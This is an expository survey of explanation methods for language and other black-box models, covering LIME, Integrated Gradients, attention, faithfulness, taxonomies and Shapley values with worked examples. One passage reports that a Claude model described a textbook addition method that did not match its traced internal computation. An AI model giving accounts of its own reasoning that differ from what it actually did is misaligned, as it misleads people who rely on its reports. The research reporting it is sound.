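# Surveys of Black-Box Explanation Methods and the Use of SHAP in Language Processing

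## Black-box models and ways to explain them

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose reasoning its users cannot see or cannot follow. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use such models to make predictions about people. Explanation methods are meant to show the reasons behind a model's output. For text models, they usually produce a feature attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) reviews more than 110 methods for language models alone. SHAP, the most widely used family, takes its scoring rule from cooperative game theory. These scores are easy to produce but hard to check, because the people who need them don't already know how the model works.

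A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is so complicated that even its developers may not know what it has learned. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) give examples of both in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. The company Northpointe treated the workings of COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, as a trade secret. In the other example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Accuracy figures do not reveal this error if the test photographs have the same snowy backgrounds.

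### From a sentence to a probability

*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and software, gives the numbers for a small classifier that sorts English sentences into positive and negative. One of its inputs is "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that the model processes as units. This sentence becomes 16 tokens, including a marker at each end and two tokens for "HuggingFace". The tokenizer then replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary.

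The model then turns every integer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the 16 vectors through a series of layers. The layers mix the vectors with one another, so the vector for each word depends on the words around it. A final component, the head, reduces the layers' output to raw scores of −1.56 for "negative" and 1.61 for "positive". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.04 and 0.96 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the two exponentials.

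This model is a black box even though anyone can download it and print every number in it, because the 12,288 numbers that leave the last layer are unlabeled and nobody can tell from them why the answer was 0.96. A feature attribution addresses the narrower question of how much each token contributed to that 0.96, compared with what the output would have been without that token. A language model has no single natural way to leave a word out, so an explanation method must choose a baseline to stand in for the absent word, which may be a deletion, a blank or some other text.

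### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to avoid opacity is to use a model that people can read. Guidotti and colleagues list three kinds that researchers generally accept as readable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and linear models, which add up one weighted term per feature. Even these are readable only while they are small, and the literature measures size roughly, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. Text is harder because most models can use words only after a program converts them into vectors, and even a short rule about entry 412 of a vector would mean nothing to a reader.

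Most work on language models therefore uses post-hoc explanation, which explains an already trained model from outside. One common tool is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. Guidotti and colleagues measure how closely it does so by its fidelity, which they compute like accuracy but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. A surrogate that matches the black box on 95 of 100 inputs has a fidelity of 0.95, no matter how often both are wrong. It may also reach the same outputs in a different way.

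A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while a local explanation covers one prediction. The two can differ and both be correct, because a word that decides the prediction for one film review may hardly matter across ten thousand. Methods also differ in the access they need. Some need only to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, so they work on a commercial system behind a web interface. Others need the model's weights and intermediate values.

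Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against assuming that a model is interpretable because it was designed to be. They argue that claims of inherent interpretability must be verified with the same tests used for post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which many researchers considered transparent until experiments cast doubt on it.

### LIME

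LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it to fit a linear surrogate around a single input. For a text, LIME makes many copies with random words missing and records the black box's output f(z) for each copy z. It gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original text x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

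Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still contains. A cap on the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the result short, and the coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

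LIME's inventors acknowledge that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it. For example, the effect of "not good" is not the sum of the separate effects of "not" and "good". Researchers call the difference an interaction. The inventors also thought that weighting made LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

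### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so anyone with access to the model's internals can get them with little extra computation. But gradients can be badly misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that relied on it would give x no credit, even though x is the only input and has moved the output from 0 to 1.

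Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

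"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline of all-zero vectors for text. This baseline doesn't correspond to any sentence a person could type, but the paper justifies it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. On a model that sorted questions by the type of answer wanted, integrated gradients picked out sensible phrases such as "how many" for numerical questions. It also showed that "charles" was a trigger for the yes/no class. The paper acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between features.

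### Attention weights

Many language models use attention to combine their vectors. In the simplest form of attention, the model computes a score for every position in the text, turns the scores into weights αₜ that sum to one, and passes on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ of the vectors hₜ. The weights are available for every prediction without extra computation, and a review with its words coloured by weight looks very much like an explanation.

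In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mainly using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In one example, a network put much of its attention on "waste" in a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning firmly negative. Holding the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that favoured "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Attention also agreed poorly with gradients. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and about 0.1 on one newsgroup task.

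In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the rest of their argument. They objected that the alternative weights did not come from a trained model, since Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new ones separately for each review. They also found that some of the tasks were poor tests of attention. When they forced all the weights to be equal, F1 on a news-sorting task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was doing almost nothing there that needed explaining. They then trained a model to produce rival weights and gave several sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On IMDb, that network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival ones, so the original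 weights evidently carried some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides *an* explanation, but not necessarily *the* explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, while Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken and that a filtered version of the weights does have a causal role. More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it failed, so the weights did not separate the two outcomes. It is probably safest to read attention weights as showing where information can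 flow, not whether the model used it. The weights can also be manipulated. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put almost no attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The gender experiment produces an explanation that would satisfy a reader but is false. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. People would find a list of the words they say they would rely on themselves perfectly plausible, even though it would have no connection with the model.

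Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Researchers traced two parallel computations, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is correct and is the explanation a reader would expect, but it does not match the computations the researchers traced. Anthropic says its tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the account of two paths may itself be incomplete.

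Many researchers nonetheless rely on such descriptions. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involve step-by-step written reasoning. They estimate that 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, treat the written steps as an account of the model's internal computation and base a central claim on it.

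Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people can say only whether the explanation matches what they expect. An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret, because either the model reasons oddly or the explanation is wrong. Separate evidence can help show which is true. In the newsgroup classifier example, "posting" looked absurd as a reason, but the count of that word in the training data made it credible.

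They also think the question should be how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and that asking for a yes or no is a mistake. Every explanation short of the full model leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. There is no agreed scale for measuring faithfulness, and it is not obvious how to build one.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

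Literature surveys show which methods exist and how their inventors tested them, but they can be no more reliable than the papers they cover. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers typically use a single test of faithfulness, so findings from different studies are often incompatible.

Theorems about explanation methods give limited certainty. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its class that always treats interchangeable features alike, but they do not prove that the properties they start from are the right ones. One of these properties is that two networks with identical outputs on every input must receive identical explanations. Lyu and colleagues reject it because two sorting algorithms can return the same list by entirely different procedures. Violating a property shows that a method is unfaithful if faithfulness really requires that property,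 but a method that satisfies all the known ones may still be unfaithful.

Researchers test explanation methods in several ways. Some tests measure how much computation an algorithm needs and how close a fast approximation comes to the exact score, but not whether the exact score describes the model. Others delete the highest-scoring words and check how the model's output changes, but this means giving the model broken sentences. In a third kind, researchers build the model or its data so that they know in advance which words the model must use. This comes closest to a direct check of faithfulness, though a method that finds a planted shortcut may not work as well on an ordinary model.

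User studies measure whether explanations help or persuade people, not whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasoning.

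Reports from real use show how practitioners used an explanation and sometimes describe a real fault it helped them find. They seldom include a comparison group, and they can omit cases where an explanation misled an engineer who never noticed.

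## The taxonomy of Guidotti et al. and later general surveys

By 2018 there were so many explanation methods that it was hard to choose one. Each paper tended to define interpretability in its own way, and different research communities meant different things by an explanation. In August of that year, Guidotti and colleagues published a survey of the literature in *ACM Computing Surveys*. They wanted researchers to be able to look up suitable methods by problem, type of black box and kind of explanation needed. Later surveys have changed many of the labels but kept most of the main divisions.

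### Four problems

In the survey's notation, b is the black box, which turns an input x into a decision b(x), and c is a predictor that a person can read. A process f builds c, and an "explanation logic" ε turns c into an explanation for a user. Guidotti and colleagues use these symbols to define four problems. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative can illustrate all four.

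Given b and a set of inputs X, solving the model explanation problem means building a readable predictor c = f(b, X) that describes the behaviour of b as a whole, then deriving an explanation E = ε(c, X) from it. For the review classifier, c might be a small decision tree that splits reviews by the words they contain, and E might be the tree itself or a ranking of words derived from it. X can be the training data, another sample or empty, because f may generate new inputs and use b to label them.

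The outcome explanation problem concerns a single input x. The explanation is e = ε(c, x), where c = f(b, x) only has to be readable for decisions near x. If c is a tree fitted to variations of one review, e could be the path that review follows through the tree.

The solution to the model inspection problem is a picture or text r = f(b, X) that represents some property of b, such as how the output changes with the length of a review. The problem does not require a readable predictor.

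A solution to the transparent box design problem learns a readable model c directly from training data D and its true labels, without a black box. The explanations ε(c, x) and ε(c, X) therefore come from the model that makes the decisions. The other three problems belong to what most researchers call post-hoc explanation.

None of these definitions includes a test of whether the explanation is right. In the preprint of the survey, Guidotti and colleagues' definitions of model and outcome explanation required c to be able to mimic b, but the journal version mentions mimicry only in the surrounding text. Under a literal reading of the journal definitions, any readable model derived from b solves the problem, however badly it imitates b. A separate measure, fidelity, is needed to assess how well the model imitates b.

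### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is accuracy with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels:

fidelity(c) = (number of test inputs with c(x) = b(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Suppose the review classifier is poor and labels only 120 of 200 test reviews correctly, an accuracy of 0.60. A surrogate gives the same label as the classifier on 190 of the 200, so its fidelity is 0.95. If the classifier was right on six of the ten reviews where they differ and wrong on four, the surrogate is right on 114 + 4 = 118 reviews, and its accuracy is 0.59. The surrogate's accuracy should be low, because an explanation of a bad model has to reproduce the model's mistakes. A readable model that was right on 180 reviews would be a much better classifier but a worse surrogate. It could agree with the black box on at most 140 reviews (the 120 that the black box gets right and 20 that both get wrong),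 for a fidelity of at most 0.70.

A rule can also have high fidelity and explain very little. If the black box classifies 190 of the 200 reviews as positive, the rule "always answer positive" has a fidelity of 0.95 but doesn't explain how the black box classifies the other ten as negative. Guidotti and colleagues note that precision, recall or F1 can replace the simple count, though these measures also compare only outputs. Recall on the negative reviews would expose this rule because it would be zero.

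### Explanators, models and data

Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by what they call the explanator, the form in which the explanation arrives. They list eight:

- decision trees;
- decision rules;
- feature importance, which gives each feature a weight;
- saliency masks, which highlight the decisive parts of an image or text;
- sensitivity analysis, which measures how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output;
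- partial dependence plots, which chart the output against one or a few features;
- prototypes, which are typical examples shown alongside a decision;
- activation maximization, which looks for the inputs that most excite a given neuron.

Some of these categories overlap. The survey describes a saliency mask as a visual form of feature importance, and for text the two differ only in whether a program prints the word scores or colours the words by score.

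Two more columns list the type of black box a method can explain and the type of data it handles. The black boxes are neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), support vector machines (which separate classes with the widest possible margin) and other non-linear models. "Agnostic" methods can explain any of them. A method may handle tables, images, text or any of these.

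Another column, headed "General", marks methods that only send inputs to the black box and read the outputs. Such a method would work on any model, even if its inventors built it for one type. A neighbouring column marks methods that change the inputs at random. Guidotti and colleagues caution that, in theory, methods for images and texts should not rely on completely random changes, because researchers had shown that tiny changes to such data can make a deep network give absurd answers. They add that LIME does rely on completely random changes in practice.

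### One method for each problem

Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is a model explanation method that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. At each node, it picks the question that best separates the network's labels, while also considering an estimate of the tree's current fidelity. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because each question divides the training set further. Trepan can have the network label as many extra inputs as it needs, so it has plenty of data for choosing even the lowest questions. The survey lists its explanation type as a decision tree, its black box as a neural network and its data as tabular.

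Guidotti and colleagues classify LIME, which fits a weighted linear model around one input, as an outcome explanation method. They list it as model-agnostic and able to produce feature importance for any type of data. They object that LIME must first convert every input into a list of ones and zeros, a format that its inventors claim, without demonstrating, that people can interpret. They also note that LIME could in principle use other interpretable models but in practice offers only linear ones.

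Partial dependence plots are a tool for model inspection. To draw one for a feature such as age, a program sets the age to the same value v in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the black box's outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ b(xᵢ with age set to v)

It repeats this for a range of ages and plots the results. The average can mislead because opposite effects cancel out. If changing the age from 40 to 60 raises the predicted risk by 0.2 for half of the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the plot shows no change. Goldstein and others therefore proposed individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for every record. All the partial dependence methods in the survey work on tables, probably because a word in a sentence has no scale along which to move it.

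Rule lists are a form of transparent box design. The model is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the case. Letham and others developed Bayesian rule lists for medical scoring. A list for film reviews might read:

1. if the review contains "waste", negative;
2. otherwise, if it contains "not" and "bad", positive;
3. otherwise, if it contains "bad", negative;
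4. otherwise, positive.

A reader can see how this model works without a surrogate, but the rules take some care to read. Taken alone, rule 3 seems to treat "bad" as a sign of a negative review, but it applies only to reviews that contain neither "waste" nor "not". Guidotti and colleagues make the general point that a reader cannot interpret a rule in an ordered list without the rules above it.

### What the survey contains

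The survey's four main tables have 77 entries. They cover 74 different methods, because three methods appear under two problems each. Sorted by the type of data, the entries are very uneven:

| Problem | Entries | Tables | Images | Text | Any data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome explanation | 22 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Model inspection | 20 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
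| Transparent box design | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only two of the 77 entries are specific to text. In one, Lei and others trained a model to pick out a rationale, a short, coherent piece of the text that must be enough on its own for the prediction. In the other, Radford and others found that a single neuron in a trained network could distinguish positive from negative text about as well as strong existing systems. Eight more entries apply to any type of data, but the survey mostly covers explanations of models for tables and images, so it offers little evidence about explanations of language models.

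The survey by Guidotti et al. neither lists nor cites SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee had published in 2017. Timing can't be the whole reason, because the survey's tables include several other methods from 2017 and two from 2018. The survey does list an older, related method, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko published in 2010. It uses coalitional game theory to calculate how much each feature value contributed to a single prediction. It works on any black box, though they tested it only on tabular data. Guidotti et al. put it under outcome explanation, in the row directly above LIME.

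In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues had filed the same method under transparent box design, among models that are readable from the start. That was an odd place for a technique that explains any black box. In the journal version, they also moved a method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which reconstructs images from a network's internal representation, from transparent box design to model inspection. Outcome explanation grew from seven entries in the preprint to 22 in the journal. The methods themselves had not changed, so these moves suggest that the boundaries between categories are unclear.

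Other placements in the journal version are debatable. Integrated Gradients scores the features behind a single prediction, which sounds like outcome explanation, but it is listed under model inspection. Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight parts of an image, is listed under outcome explanation. The definition of outcome explanation requires a readable predictor c, but this does not justify separating the two methods, since neither builds one in any ordinary sense. Lei and others' rationales are also under outcome explanation, even though the black box learns to produce them during its own training. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some methods they list under outcome explanation could equally go under inspection, and vice versa.

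### Open questions in the 2018 survey

The survey's main conclusion is that researchers do not agree on what an explanation is. Some papers offer a set of rules, others a tree or a prototype, and there is no common formalism for the properties an explanation must have. Guidotti and colleagues use a working definition of an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to people.

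Fidelity covers at least part of the first requirement. For the second, Guidotti et al. found no work that seriously tried to measure how comprehensible an explanation is. Most papers used the size of the model instead, which can mislead even for a simple rule list. A list may contain a hundred conditions, but if most inputs meet one of the first few rules, a reader who wants to understand one decision has little to read. The average number of conditions checked per input would be a fairer measure, though it describes single explanations rather than the model. Comprehensibility also depends on the reader's expertise and available time, and few papers considered either. In the preprint, they stated that nobody had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. In the journal version, they credit two papers with doing so.

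Guidotti and colleagues also noticed that every method they reviewed assumes the person explaining the model knows all the features it uses. A lender's model might link an applicant's form to other databases, and an explanation built from the form alone would then attribute effects of the linked data to the applicant's answers. The same can happen with a commercial chatbot, whose operator may add instructions or retrieved documents to what the user typed. Guidotti and colleagues set aside two practical questions because the literature had too little on them: whether the explainer may query the black box freely or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and what to do when some features are unknown.

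### Later surveys

In 2020 Barredo Arrieta and others published a survey centred on responsible AI, the use of AI in real organisations with fairness, explainability and accountability at its core. It treats interpretability as a passive characteristic, how far a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything done to clarify the model's inner workings. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, describe the survey's classification as similar to earlier ones, with a separate taxonomy for deep learning.

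Bodria and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2018 survey, reorganised its taxonomy by data type. A journal version followed in 2023. A reader first looks up tables, images or text, and then the type of explanation. For text, the main types are highlighted words and attention, but prototypes and counterfactuals can also be used. A counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different prediction. In their example, a model classifies "The movie is not that bad" as positive, but removing "not" makes the prediction negative.

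Three pairs of labels largely replace the four problems as a way to classify methods. A method is intrinsic or post-hoc, global or local, and model-agnostic or model-specific, though a few methods carry both labels of a pair. SHAP, for example, is both local and global, because its values explain single predictions and users can pool them over many inputs. The table of methods for text has 15 entries, all post-hoc and local. SHAP appears only in the table for tabular data, where a note says that it works on any data.

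The new labels are not always consistent with the old ones. The 2018 survey classifies Trepan as a general method because it only queries the network, while Bodria and colleagues call it model-specific. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backwards through a network one layer at a time. The 2018 survey treats it as specific to neural networks, but the later survey's table for tabular data marks it as model-agnostic. The later label is almost certainly wrong, since the method needs access to every layer.

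Bodria and colleagues also ran some of the methods, including a comparison on text, and measured properties that the 2018 survey had left aside. One is stability, which they define as

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation of x and x′ ranges over similar inputs. L is large when a small change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. (They write that a higher value is better, which must be a slip.) Stability has the same weakness as fidelity. A method that gave every review the same word scores would have L = 0 and tell the user nothing. They also apply fidelity differently, comparing the surrogate with the black box on the inputs used to fit the surrogate, where the 2018 survey uses test data. This will tend to flatter a surrogate that has merely memorised those inputs.

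With so many schemes available, some authors began to review the existing surveys. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that relying on a single scheme may not be enough. He discusses merging the schemes into a new taxonomy, building a database of methods, or giving users a decision tree that leads to a suitable one. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, attempted to merge existing schemes into one taxonomy.

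Recent papers largely agree on the axes for classifying explanation methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation and timing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses stage, type and scope, and stresses that a method's position on one axis does not determine its position on the others, although most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Papers agree less about where individual methods belong. The pathology paper treats attention weights as an intrinsic explanation because the model computes them anyway, while Bodria and colleagues list attention-based methods for text as post-hoc. The two labels suggest quite different levels of trust in the weights, and neither settles the dispute over attention as an explanation.

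The same decision tree can be a transparent model in one project and a post-hoc explanation in another, depending on how it is used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) excludes decision trees and rules that make the predictions themselves, but includes them when they act as surrogates for a black box.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) probably has the widest range of the recent general surveys. It covers models from inherently interpretable ones to large language models, which also have their own surveys, such as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). Mumuni and Mumuni include techniques that use a language model to explain another model. These techniques do not fit well into the 2018 definitions, which derive model and outcome explanations from a predictor that a person can read. A language model that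 writes explanations is itself a black box, so someone has to check its explanations as well.

The newest review, by Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*, finds that researchers still disagree on the basic terms. Some hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, others reverse the order, and many use the two words interchangeably. Zhong also points out that a hybrid method, such as one that uses feature attributions to guide the search for a counterfactual, can have several valid labels. Zhong proposes recording the steps by which a method turns data, model and output into an explanation for a particular person, along with the sources and assumptions behind each step. The review is selective by design, so it cannot show how common any of these positions is.

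### Same label, different explanations

A taxonomy is most useful for ruling methods out. Someone who can reach a model only through a web interface cannot use Integrated Gradients, and someone who wants to understand a single decision has little use for Trepan. A taxonomy can also show where there is little research, as the text column in the 2018 survey does. But it sorts methods by what they need and what they produce, so a faithful method and an unfaithful one can fall in the same category. Zhong states that placing a method in a framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

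Bodria and colleagues compared several methods that all produce post-hoc, local saliency maps. On a photograph of an ice hockey game whose correct label was "puck", LIME highlighted the ice, Grad-CAM the fans and a method called RISE the player, while two others highlighted the player's stick. The classification puts these methods in the same category, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these answers. The methods also differed in speed. On images of this kind, LIME took about 50 seconds and Grad-CAM about a quarter of a second.

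Even a much narrower category of methods leaves important choices open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys only methods that split a single prediction into a sum of feature scores, yet it needs separate classifications for value functions and baselines, and a checklist of what users should report. Two SHAP explanations of the same sentence would have identical labels on all the usual axes even if one replaced absent words with a mask token and the other deleted them.

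Bodria and colleagues found a similar case in census data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the DALEX software package to explain one prediction in two ways. The person's sex raised the prediction in the plot based on Shapley values but lowered it in the breakdown plot. Both methods are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic feature attributions, but a breakdown plot adds the features one after another in a single order, while a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders.

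## From the Shapley value to SHAP

The idea of averaging a contribution over all possible orders comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups can divide what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average, now called the Shapley value, in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game and notes that researchers have applied it to economics and politics. To apply it to a language model, a researcher has to treat the words of a text as the players.

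### The formula

A game has a set N of M players. Any subset S is a coalition, and the value function v(S) gives what that coalition earns without the other players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. If employee i joins a group S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. This contribution usually depends on who is already in S. For example, a second driver adds a lot if the firm has two vans but nothing if it has only one.

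Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time in random order and to pay each player their average marginal contribution over all M! orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, the players after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are M! orders in total.

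For a text, the players are its tokens, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. Chen and colleagues point out that treating a machine-learning model as a game requires deciding what an absent feature means, and a different choice of baseline can change every score.

### "Not bad film"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these invented probabilities of "positive" for the phrase "not bad film" and for the same phrase with some words removed.

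| None | not | bad | film | not, bad | not, film | bad, film | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Three words can arrive in six orders. If "not" arrives first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, a contribution of −0.10. If "bad" comes next, it raises the probability to 0.80, a contribution of +0.40, and "film" then adds nothing. The other orders work the same way:

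| Order of arrival | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.30** | **0** | **0** |

The Shapley values are therefore 0.30 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0 for "film". They add up to 0.30, the difference between the output for the whole phrase and the output for no words.

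"Bad" scores zero because its effects cancel out. Adding it raises the output by 0.40 if "not" is already present and lowers it by 0.40 if "not" has yet to be added, and each happens in half of the orders. "Film" also scores zero, but because it never changes the output. The three scores alone don't distinguish these cases, although deleting "film" from the phrase would leave the probability at 0.80 and deleting "bad" would halve it.

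### The four axioms

Shapley did not choose the average for convenience. He proved that his formula is the only way of dividing the total that always satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole change in output: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry.** Two tokens that always have the same effect get the same score: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
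- **Dummy.** A token that never has an effect gets zero: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Additivity.** If two value functions are added together, so are the scores: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

The core of the proof is that every value function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of simple games, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out. Each game has a fixed value if a certain group of players is present and zero otherwise. For "not bad film", the classifier's probability is 0.50, minus 0.10 if "not" is present, minus 0.40 if "bad" is present, plus 0.80 if both are. These four numbers reproduce all eight probabilities in the first table.

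The axioms determine each word's share in every simple game. The dummy axiom gives zero to every word outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency together require an equal split within it. Additivity then allows the results to be summed across games. "Not" gets −0.10 plus half of 0.80, for a total of 0.30, and "bad" gets −0.40 plus half of 0.80, for a total of zero.

The 0.80 interaction between the two words is the largest effect in the phrase, but the explanation shows it only as two equal halves, one of which cancels the separate effect of "bad". The symmetry axiom requires this equal split because neither word can produce the 0.80 without the other, even though most English speakers would probably say that "not" acts on "bad" and that the two have quite different roles.

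### Early uses in statistics and machine learning

Statisticians used the Shapley value to compare the predictors in a regression before anyone used it to explain single predictions. When predictors are strongly correlated, the usual coefficients are unreliable, and a useful predictor can seem to make a negative contribution. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) treats the predictors as players and finds that the Shapley value gives consistent results even then. The method is slow because it needs a separate regression for every subset of predictors. Chen and colleagues add that retraining is an unsatisfying way to explain an existing model, because it produces different models.

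Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions and avoided the retraining. Their value function fills in the ignored features with all their possible values and averages the model's predictions. They objected to earlier general methods because these changed one feature at a time. In their example, "1 OR 1", the answer is still certain to be 1 if either value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time gives neither any importance. A review that calls a film both "superb" and "excellent" could cause the same error.

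The Shapley value avoids this problem by also including the case where both values are hidden. The result then has a ¾ chance of being 1, since three of the four possible pairs give 1. Revealing either value raises this chance to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Each value therefore contributes ¼ when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed second, an average of ⅛.

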